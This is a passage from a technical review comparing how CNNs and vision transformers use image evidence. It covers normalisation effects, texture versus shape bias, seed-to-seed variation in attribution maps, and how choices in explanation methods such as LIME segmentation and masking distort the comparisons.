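To find out what made ConvNeXt and Swin so compositional, Jiang and colleagues first shrank their receptive fields by training a ConvNeXt with 3×3 filters and a Swin with attention windows of 4×4 patches in the first two stages. They then trained versions of these smaller-field networks with group or batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation.

| Version | ConvNeXt-T: accuracy | ConvNeXt-T: sub-explanations | Swin-T: accuracy | Swin-T: sub-explanations |
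|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 82.1% | 5,360 | 81.2% | 7,268 |
| Smaller receptive field, layer normalisation | 81.3% | 3,090 | 81.1% | 4,276 |
| Smaller receptive field, group normalisation | 82.0% | 7,477 | 81.1% | 7,039 |
| Smaller receptive field, batch normalisation | 80.8% | 673 | 80.6% | 943 |

The smaller receptive field reduced the count by about 40% in both networks. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced it by a further 78% in both, to nearly the level of the CNNs, and lowered accuracy by only half a point. The similar responses of a CNN and a transformer are the best evidence in the study that normalisation itself is responsible.

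Group normalisation more than doubled ConvNeXt's count and raised Swin's by 65%, so Jiang and colleagues oversimplify when they treat it as equivalent to layer normalisation. They also conclude that batch normalisation makes a network disjunctive, with more and smaller sets. Batch normalisation clearly made the evidence less additive, but it gave more and smaller sets only in comparison with group normalisation. In ConvNeXt, the versions with batch and layer normalisation both had 9.3 sets per image, with about 6.5 patches each, while the version with group normalisation had 6.6 sets of 8.0 patches.

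Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that layer and group normalisation work across channels, so a channel with a very large value also raises the standard deviation by which the others are divided. Batch normalisation does not limit such a channel in this way, so a few strong responses can dominate the prediction, and confidence collapses if the patch that triggers one of them disappears. They checked this in the last block of each network by sorting the channels by their average peak value. With batch normalisation, the top channels stood out much more. This agrees with the explanation but does not prove it, because they did not limit the dominant channels and repeat the count.

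When Jiang and colleagues revealed the parts of a blurred image to the batch-normalised ConvNeXt in order of importance, the network's average confidence along the way was higher than on the complete image. This counts against the rival explanation that blur itself might lower the network's confidence, whatever its evidence, because a mostly blurred image departs from the fixed averages that batch normalisation uses after training.

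*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found that adding batch normalisation to a network shifted it towards non-robust features, which help on ordinary images but which an attacker can overturn with tiny changes to the pixels. Layer and group normalisation also caused this shift, so on this measure the difference is between networks with one of these layers and networks with none.

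### Distillation and data augmentation

Training can undo the apparent effect of a classifier's design. Distillation from a CNN reduced the number of sub-explanations from 2,408 to 468 for DeiT-S and from 3,862 to 334 for PiT-S. Their minimal sets became smaller and more numerous, as in the newer CNNs. Jiang and colleagues repeated the DeiT-S comparison with three random seeds for each version. The ordinary version averaged 3,731 sub-explanations (standard deviation 1,257) and the distilled version averaged 432 (standard deviation 65), a gap far larger than the variation between runs. A transformer with layer normalisation can therefore behave like a CNN if it is distilled from one, and the effect is about as strong as that of batch normalisation.

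The ResNet50s trained with newer recipes, which include stronger data augmentation (randomly cropping, recolouring or mixing training images), had three or four more minimal sets per image than the original, and each set was about a patch smaller. The number of sub-explanations at most doubled. The newer training thus made the ResNet more disjunctive, but not nearly as compositional as a Swin. The recipes also differ in other respects, so augmentation may not account for all of the change.

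### Showing one network's pixels to another

Sub-explanations describe how a network combines its evidence but not whether two networks use the same evidence. To find out, Jiang and colleagues used cross-testing, a step missing from the comparison by Kelly and colleagues. They make an attribution map with one network and use it to compute the insertion score s of a second, which is its average confidence as the most important pixels reappear first. To compare networks with different typical confidence, they rescale it to

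(s − b) / (t − b)

where t is the second network's average confidence on intact images and b is its average on fully blurred ones. A high score means that the pixels important to the first network are also enough for the second.

The maps came from iGOS++, which needs access to the network's gradients, so this part of the study is not model-agnostic. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes how iGOS++ uses integrated gradients to search for a mask that lowers the class score when it hides pixels and raises the score when it reveals them. The test that follows needs only the network's outputs, so an analyst could repeat it with RISE maps.

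The table gives the rescaled scores for six of the networks.

| Map made with | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-S, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
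| DeiT-S, distilled | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Each network does best with its own map, but most of the others also reach at least three quarters of their normal confidence with that map. So the networks use much of the same evidence, even though their highest-ranked pixels differ.

When Jiang and colleagues projected all the scores onto a plane, the networks formed rough clusters: older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, ordinary transformers and distilled transformers. Distillation moved the transformers towards the CNNs. ResNet50 scored 0.76 with DeiT-S's maps and 0.84 with those of the distilled version. The batch-normalised ConvNeXt and Swin still clustered with their own families, which suggests that normalisation changed how these networks combine evidence more than where they find it. The clusters are not sharply separated. The ConvNeXt with small filters scored 0.77 with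 both the original ConvNeXt's maps and Swin-T's.

In the table, ConvNeXt scores 0.82 with VGG19's maps, but VGG19 scores only 0.65 with ConvNeXt's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the older CNNs use fewer features, and that newer networks use these and others. Two other causes could produce the same pattern. VGG19 may perform worse on partly blurred images, or ConvNeXt's maps may be worse in general, since Swin-T and DeiT-S also score lower with them than with VGG19's.

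A check with grey in place of the blur suggests the second cause. ConvNeXt then reached an insertion score of 0.71 with VGG19's map but only 0.68 with its own. With Score-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on the output, ConvNeXt scored 0.75 with VGG19's map and 0.63 with its own. If a network scores higher with another network's map than with its own, its own map is a poor record of the features it uses. The asymmetry is therefore only weak evidence that old networks use a subset of the new ones' features.

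Combining different networks helped, as it did with the authenticity ratings. ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet50 have accuracies of 82.1%, 81.2% and 80.0%, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 82.9%.

### Texture against shape

None of these maps can separate texture from shape, so researchers have to alter the texture or shape directly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to combine the shape of one category with the texture of a second. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

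"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" tested people and four CNNs on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, drawn from 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, although only the data had changed and not the architecture. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76% to 60%, but training on both versions and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one restored it.

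Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) separated the causes more carefully in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. With standard training, the shape bias of their four CNN designs ranged from 11% to 28%. Replacing convolution with self-attention made no substantial difference. Augmenting the images with colour changes, blur and noise, cropping them less severely, and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Standard cropping encourages a preference for texture, probably because it often removes much of an object's outline.

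The shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. The answers of Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives its shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% matched neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that a model right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that is right 80% and 20% of the time. They also asked people to identify the two cues in the conflict images, and found that people often disagreed about the texture.

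### Removing one cue at a time

A conflict test measures which cue a classifier prefers when two disagree, not how much it relies on each cue, meaning how much worse it does on ordinary images when that cue is missing. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict images also favour texture, because the texture covers the background as well as the object and carries some colour and local shape. The people in the 2018 experiments answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

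Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Classifier | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
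|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Removing local shape reduced the standard ResNet50's accuracy far more than removing texture did, and Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that CNNs have an inherent texture bias. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6×6 shuffle, bringing it level with ConvNeXt and close to the ViT. Comparing an old ResNet with a new ViT would therefore have suggested a large difference between CNNs and transformers, when most of that difference comes from training. EfficientNet, however, stayed at 24%, so design or capacity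 may still matter. Modern training recipes also hide or mix pieces of the training images, which may have prepared those networks for shuffled images.

The features a classifier uses also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on medical and satellite images, and found that the models trained on medical images tended to depend on colour and those trained on satellite images on texture.

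Comparing the columns assumes that each treatment removes about as much information. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the filter left 52% of the texture and the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, take up this objection. (This is a different team from the one that counted sub-explanations.) They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is

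SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0 if altering images leaves their categories as separable as before, and it rises as the categories blend together. Researchers blurred images to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape, at many strengths, and compared treatments with similar SDI. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

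The reversal is less decisive than it looks, because Jiang, Luo and colleagues changed the treatments as well as matching them. At one pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Blurring also softens outlines, so part of that loss may come from lost shape information. The SDI also depends on measurements that may not weigh shape and texture as a network does.

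The comparison between transformers and CNNs is more reliable, since every network received the same altered images. At those settings, five transformers kept 84% of their accuracy on average under either blur or warping, while the CNNs kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping. But the two groups were also trained differently, and ConvNeXt did no better than ResNet50 under blur.

Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and suppression by presenting each cue alone, in 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. They measure sensitivity as the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct category in the network's full list of answers. A ResNet-50's sensitivity to texture made up 0.49 of its total sensitivity to the two cues, so it had almost no preference. On the older conflict images, they report a texture preference of 0.77 for the same network.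 The new result is balanced partly because they chose categories in which a single cue is distinctive and CNNs can recognise it. Swin was more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT, which Kim and colleagues attribute to Swin's building up from small windows to the whole image.

### The same patches in a different order

"Shape" can mean the form of an ear or the arrangement of ears, body and tail. To test the arrangement alone, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. The patches might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Local texture is identical within a pair, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two animals. A network scores a point if it classifies both pictures correctly, and guessing among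 the nine categories would get fewer than 2% of pairs right.

The clearest comparison among the 86 networks is between two ViT-B/16 transformers, one trained on labelled images and the other, SigLIP, on images with captions. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76% and 75%, but the first solved 24% of the pairs and SigLIP solved 78%. Training on repainted images, which strongly raises shape bias in the conflict test, hardly changed the share of pairs solved. It may teach a network to ignore texture but not how the parts fit together.

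Doshi and colleagues also tested how two of the transformers use attention. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, solved 61% of the pairs. Restricting each patch's attention in the middle layers to neighbours one or two patches away sharply reduced this score, while restricting attention to more distant patches had little effect. The same intervention affected the ViT-B/16 trained on labels much less. Its design allows long-range attention, but its training led it to rely on such attention less.

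## Do two classifiers of the same design get the same explanation?

Two classifiers of the same design often get different explanations. Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can get clearly different maps for the same photograph because their training started from different random weights. A difference between the maps of a ResNet and a ViT is therefore weak evidence about design until we know how much the maps of two ResNets differ. Most comparisons of architectures use one trained copy of each, so they cannot separate the effect of design from that of chance.

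### Separating design from chance

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Suppose an analyst trains several copies of designs A and B with different seeds and makes a map of the same image for each copy. Let μ be the average map of a design, and σ the standard deviation of each pixel's score around that average. The expected squared distance between the map of one copy of A and the map of one copy of B is

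D(A, B) = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + ‖σ_A‖² + ‖σ_B‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all pixels. For two copies of A, the expected squared distance is D(A, A) = 2‖σ_A‖². The part that comes from the design is therefore

‖μ_A − μ_B‖² = D(A, B) − ½ · [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

If the distance between maps from different designs is 0.7, and the distances between maps from copies of the same design are 0.5 for one design and 0.7 for the other, subtracting the within-design average of 0.6 leaves only 0.1 attributable to the difference in design. An analyst with one copy of each design can measure only the between-design distance of 0.7. The subtraction also removes the noise from LIME's random masks, as long as every map uses a newly drawn set of masks.

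Using more images cannot make up for training too few copies of each design. If the design made no difference, every way of dividing the copies into two equal groups would be equally likely to show the largest gap between the groups' explanations. With three copies of each design, there are only 10 such divisions, so the division by design would show the largest gap 10% of the time by chance. With four copies of each, there are 35 divisions, and the chance falls to about 3%.

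### Rashomon sets and underspecification

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) explains, a Rashomon set contains models that perform about equally well on the same task, and a tolerance ε sets how much worse than the best a model may be:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

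F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the average error of model f on new data of the same kind, and f* is the best model in F.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar error. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Suppose, for example, that every training and test photograph shows either a whole cat or no cat. A classifier computes its score as w₁ · head + w₂ · body, where each part counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data. A classifier that uses only the head, one that uses only the body and one that uses both equally all classify the test photographs perfectly, but LIME gives each a different map.

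The AND and OR classifiers from the earlier example also agree on every image of a whole cat. They disagree only on images of half a cat, and the training data contain none. LIME and similar methods test classifiers on images like these, where training constrains their outputs least. The maps of two copies may therefore differ more than the copies' outputs on ordinary photographs do.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data lead a model to use the wrong feature. In one such case, a CNN for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had made around suspicious spots. Because the marks predicted the label in the data, any accurate copy would tend to use them. Agreement between copies suggests that the data determine which feature they use, but not that the feature is appropriate. In their own experiments, D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks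 for photographs, medical images and other data, changing only the random seed. Copies with nearly the same test accuracy performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

### Telling two copies apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, fine-tuned a 121-layer DenseNet several times to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. They changed only settings that should not matter to the task, such as the seed and the order of the training images. For each pair of copies, they made maps of the test images and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify which copy a map came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the explanations is

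C = 1 − average of 2 · |M − 0.5| over all pairs

Consistency is 1 if the logistic regression does no better than chance (M = 0.5) and 0 if it is always right (M = 1). The last column of the table shows the approximate average accuracy calculated from each consistency.

| Classifier | Task | Explanation method | Consistency | Accuracy in telling copies apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 33% | 83% |
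| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 17% | 92% |
| Three DenseNet-121s combined | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 34% | 83% |
| ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 0% | 100% |
| Small CNN with two convolutional layers | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 7% | 97% |
| Ten ResNets combined | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 22% | 89% |
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | SHAP | 94% | 53% |

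The abstract contrasts 33% for deep networks with 94% for kernel methods, but the 33% comes from X-rays and the 94% from digits. On digits, the deep networks scored between 0% and 22%, so the gap is even wider.

The support vector machine, the kernel method here, classifies an image by its similarity to selected training examples. Its training problem has a single best solution, so every run ends with almost the same classifier. Its high score shows that SHAP produces similar maps for similar models, so noise in SHAP is an unlikely cause of the low scores. The high score is not evidence that the machine uses better features, because it results from training picking the same member of the Rashomon set every time.

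Consistency is good at detecting a difference between copies but poor at showing its size, so a score of 33% does not mean that the maps share a third of their highlighted area. If one copy always gave a corner of the image slightly higher scores, the logistic regression could identify every map, and consistency would be 0 even if the maps looked identical to a person. Maps that differed greatly but without any regular pattern would be hard to tell apart and could score close to 1. In the X-rays that Watson and colleagues display, the differences lie partly in the lungs and heart, which matter for the diagnosis, and partly in the background.

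### The size of initialisation noise

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the size of the differences directly. They trained 30 copies of a network from different random weights, made a map of the same image for each copy, and computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here μ is the average map and σ is the standard deviation of each pixel's score across the copies. At a ratio of 1, the difference between a single map and the average map is typically as large as the average map itself. The cosine similarity between the maps of two copies is roughly SNR² / (1 + SNR²), and the last column shows this estimate for ResNet18. The images are from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

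| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Similarity of two ResNet18 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 0.85 |

The 30 copies of ResNet18 had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so large differences in performance cannot explain the variation in their explanations. Grad-CAM is the most stable method in the table, but its maps are the coarsest and never negative, which raises their similarity. The LIME figures come from only 50 images and may include noise from LIME's sampling.

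Giving all copies the same starting weights, while leaving the rest of training random, raised the ratio for plain gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the variation remained. In small CNNs trained on pictures of clothing, wider layers made the maps more stable, while extra layers and non-linear steps made them less so. An analyst therefore can't assume that the noise measured for one architecture applies to another. Normalisation had a large effect on how networks combine evidence, but little on how reproducible their maps are. ResNet18 had a ratio of 0.69 with batch normalisation and 0.70 with instance normalisation, which averages each channel over a single image.

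Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many copies. Averaging n copies raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, or about 5.5 for 30 copies. This suits their purpose, which is to learn what in the data predicts the label. It is less suited to auditing the one copy in service, because the average describes what copies of a design tend to use, and that copy may use something else. Much of the "noise" that averaging removes is information about the copy being audited.

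Matching models more closely on accuracy would probably not make their explanations more alike. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attribution maps within Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform almost equally well. It reports that, on image data, the maps' similarity hardly changes with the tolerance ε, the performance gap allowed within a set. Varying the starting weights often produced models with markedly different attributions, though this effect was weaker for images than for tabular data.

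### Three sources of variation

Before blaming the training run for a difference between two maps, an analyst has to rule out other causes. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, separate three comparisons, each on the same input:

| Model | Explanation method | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, run again | Random sampling and the method's settings |
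| Another training run | Same | Different solutions to the task |
| Same | Different | Disagreement between methods |

The study trained 100 small networks on each of three tables of measurements and 20 on news texts, varying only the starting weights, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. It used no images, so the results show which checks to make on image classifiers, but not how large the differences between their explanations will be.

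On a dataset of dry beans, the average distance between repeated LIME explanations of the same model fell from 0.16 with 25 samples to 0.05 with 125. But models of the same architecture could need different numbers of samples for stable explanations. On the news texts, one model needed 50 samples, 18 models needed 100, and one needed 300. The default sample counts in Captum, a widely used library, were too low for many of these models. Two copies with the same LIME settings can therefore get maps of unequal quality, and an analyst can check this by rerunning LIME on each copy.

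When Müller and colleagues compared the models using enough samples, the models' output probabilities were almost indistinguishable, but the distances between their explanations covered a wide range for most methods. They conclude that people should not reuse one model's explanation for another, however similarly the two perform. Even a routine update may change a classifier's explanations, because retraining can alter them while accuracy stays the same. When they compared different explanation methods on the same model, they found no ranking of method pairs that held across all datasets and measures.

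### Seed against architecture

*A Framework for Identifying Underspecification in Image Classification Pipeline Using Post-Hoc Analyzer* (Parajuli and Racharak, 2025) compares the effects of random seed and architecture. In one example, LIME and SHAP produced visibly different maps of the same Imagenette photograph of an English springer dog for three DenseNet121 models that differed only in their random seed.

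For the full comparison, they varied the architecture (four designs), the optimiser, or rule for updating the network's weights (four versions), and the seed (ten copies), changing one at a time. On Imagenette, the four architectures had test accuracies between 97.3% and 98.3%. For LIME, they kept the three superpixels with the largest positive weights and computed the cosine distance between the resulting sets, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Two sets of three equal-sized superpixels that share two superpixels have a distance of 1/3. They averaged the distances over images that all the models classified correctly.

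Changing the architecture altered the maps more than changing the optimiser or the seed did, on all three datasets and with both LIME and SHAP. This is direct evidence that design matters beyond chance, but the comparison probably understates the effect of the seed. On Imagenette and on photographs of cats and dogs, the models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the ten copies shared most of their starting weights, while the four architectures shared none. On handwritten digits, every model started from scratch and architecture still had the largest effect, but the ten copies were all of a shallow CNN, and Woerl and colleagues' results suggest that shallow networks vary less.

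Retraining can also test a specific claim about an architecture. *CASE* (2025) reports that DenseNet gives unusually distinct maps for different categories, and this held in all five new copies of DenseNet-201, each trained with a different seed. A property that holds across copies can belong to the design even if individual maps vary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found that attribution maps can change with the seed, but correlations between rankings of image regions were stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

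### Why frozen backbones agree more

Re Depaolini and Hasson found high agreement between copies of the same architecture, with LIME correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. These copies shared a frozen pretrained network, known as the backbone, and differed only in the head. For an image x, two such copies output h₁(B(x)) and h₂(B(x)), where B is the shared backbone and h₁ and h₂ are the heads.

To see why this raises agreement, suppose the head is linear, with weights v. Hiding region j changes the output by

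v · [B(x) − B(x without j)]

The term in brackets is the same for every copy. If hiding a region leaves the backbone's features unchanged, no head's output can change. The heads can differ only in how they weight the features, and they tend to learn similar weights because they are trained on the same task with largely the same images. The actual heads had two hidden layers, but their outputs still depended only on the backbone's features. With Grad-CAM, too, every copy's map is a weighted sum of the same feature maps.

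Full retraining also changes the term in brackets. When Watson and colleagues compared CNNs trained on digits with different seeds, the final layers responded similarly, but the convolutional layers did not. Freezing the backbone removes this second source of variation. Accordingly, when Woerl and colleagues trained every copy from scratch, the similarity between LIME maps was about 0.50, lower than the correlations with frozen backbones. The two results come from different images, settings and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

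Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one pretrained, frozen backbone for each architecture, so we also can't say how much of the low agreement between architectures comes from design. Two separately pretrained copies of ResNet152 might have disagreed too.

### Networks trained to differ

Training with different random seeds also reaches only part of a Rashomon set. In *Many Ways to be Right*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for more of it with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "stripes", and then use those concepts to predict the category. They trained ten such models together, penalizing the prediction errors of the worst one and rewarding differences between the models' concept predictions. The models shared a frozen vision transformer, but each had its own adapters, which are small trainable additions inside the transformer's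 layers. Freezing the transformer did not force the models to agree here, because the adapters could change the features.

The table compares these models with ten that differed only in their random seeds. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the models' SHAP values for the concepts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, different seeds | Accuracy, trained to differ | Similarity, different seeds | Similarity, trained to differ |
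|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 98.1% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| AwA2 (photographs of animals) | 93.1% | 96.2% | 0.93 | 0.20 |

For a picture of a tiger, one model relied mainly on "orange", "buckteeth" and "stalker", while another relied on "meat". A third gave "plankton" a negative weight and a low probability, yet the concept's SHAP value was large and positive. This makes sense because, in a linear classifier, a concept's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in this image and its average value. When the weight is negative and the value is below average, the product is positive, so the absence of plankton counts as evidence for a tiger. Feng and colleagues instead suspect an artefact of SHAP.

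These differences are in the concepts the models use and may not show up in a map of image regions, because "orange" and "stripes" describe the same fur. On AwA2, ten ordinary training runs used the concepts in nearly the same way, yet other, equally accurate models used them very differently. Agreement across seeds therefore shows what a training procedure tends to find, but an analyst can't conclude from it that every accurate model uses the concepts in the same way.

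## How much of a difference between explanations comes from the explanation method?

The explanation method can produce much of the difference between two explanation maps, and in some tests on CNNs its effect was much larger than the classifier's. The choices that matter most are how the method divides the image, how many random masks it draws, and what it puts in place of the hidden pixels. Drawing more masks reduces the random error. The error from replacing hidden pixels is harder to deal with. The same replacement can affect classifiers of different designs differently, so the error does not cancel out when an analyst compares their maps.

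### Segmentation

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares nine ways of dividing an image for LIME, all with the same ResNet-50. The network sorts scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 documents, into 16 types such as invoices and budgets. Two of the segmentations come from the standard superpixel algorithms quickshift and SLIC. SLIC forms compact clusters of pixels with similar colour and position. The other seven use the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a regular grid, or a combination of the two. The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs, the fidelity, and the insertion and deletion scores. Better explanations have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores.

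| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fidelity (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, and the rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
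| Text boxes and a 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Using only the text boxes as regions gave the best insertion and deletion scores. Adding the rest of the page as one more region made both scores much worse. With that region included, about half of the random masks turn most of the page black, so each text box's weight probably averages its effect on a normal page with its effect on a mostly black one. If so, masking causes part of the apparent effect of segmentation.

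The choice of regions also decides whether a small feature appears at all. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that occur only in one type of document, and a classifier can use them as a shortcut. On 15 of 60 pages, the map with text boxes ranked the code first. SLIC's map put the code among its top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and on the other ten the code's average rank was about 39. The paper attributes this to superpixels that merge the code with the blank paper around it. (Text boxes favour the opposite result, since they can only give credit to text.)

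A fair comparison of two architectures requires the same segmentation for both, but that is not enough. If one network relies on the code and the other on the layout of the page, explanations that use large superpixels will show the layout and hide the code.

### Random masks

LIME's random masks add noise to its weights. If all masks count about equally, and there are many more masks than regions, the standard error of a weight is roughly

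2s / √n

where n is the number of masks and s is the typical error of the linear formula on one masked image. For s = 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 masks, 0.013 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 4,000. Four times as many masks halve the noise. A finer segmentation needs more masks, because each region then has a smaller effect on the output while the noise stays about the same. The document study fits this: agreement between runs rose as the number of masks grew from 100 to 8,000, and it rose faster when there were few regions.

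LIME's noise can be moderate on ordinary photographs. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet pictures, with InceptionV3 as the classifier and the default 1,000 masks. The runs' agreement on the order of the ten strongest superpixels averaged 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the weak superpixels tends to raise this score, but noise of this size is unlikely to explain the low correlations between the LIME maps of different networks.

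A study of SHAP on tables of personal data shows that the noise can also be large. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used one random seed for training the model and another for the explainer, so that they could vary one while holding the other fixed. The explainer's seed controls which 100 rows of data SHAP uses to fill in missing features, a role that the baseline value plays for images. (It did not control every random step inside SHAP, so the separation is not perfect.)

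Retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on the two small datasets (392 and 988 people), but less on the two large ones (about 45,000 people each). For a neural network trained on one of the large datasets, about credit risk, two runs ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons. For the same type of network on the small datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

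The results also depended on how agreement was measured. On the credit data, the numerical distance between two explanations almost never exceeded a reference value for random explanations, but the top three features differed by more than their own reference value in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how the background rows were chosen. When several features have similar scores, a small change is enough to reorder them, which is also a problem for maps that highlight only the top few superpixels.

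Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random rows with a fixed number of cluster centres. The explanations from different runs then agreed much better with each other but were further from those that used the full training data, so more repeatable explanations are not necessarily more accurate. Similarly, the fixed random seed in the ReX comparison by Kelly and colleagues makes the result reproducible but does not remove any error that comes from the particular starting rectangles.

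### Classifiers that see crossword puzzles

Taking more samples does not help if the classifier's outputs on masked images are misleading. Such outputs can result from missingness bias, the distortion that arises when a classifier reacts to the mask itself as well as to the loss of what it hides. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compares this bias in a ResNet-50, which has 26 million weights, and a ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million. Both were trained on ImageNet with only basic cropping and flipping of the images.

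The researchers divided each of 10,000 validation images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For the ResNet, they painted the removed patches black. For the ViT, they deleted the tokens of those patches and ran the network on the rest, so it received no black squares. A ViT allows this, unlike a CNN, because its tokens carry their positions with them and its attention layers accept any number of tokens.

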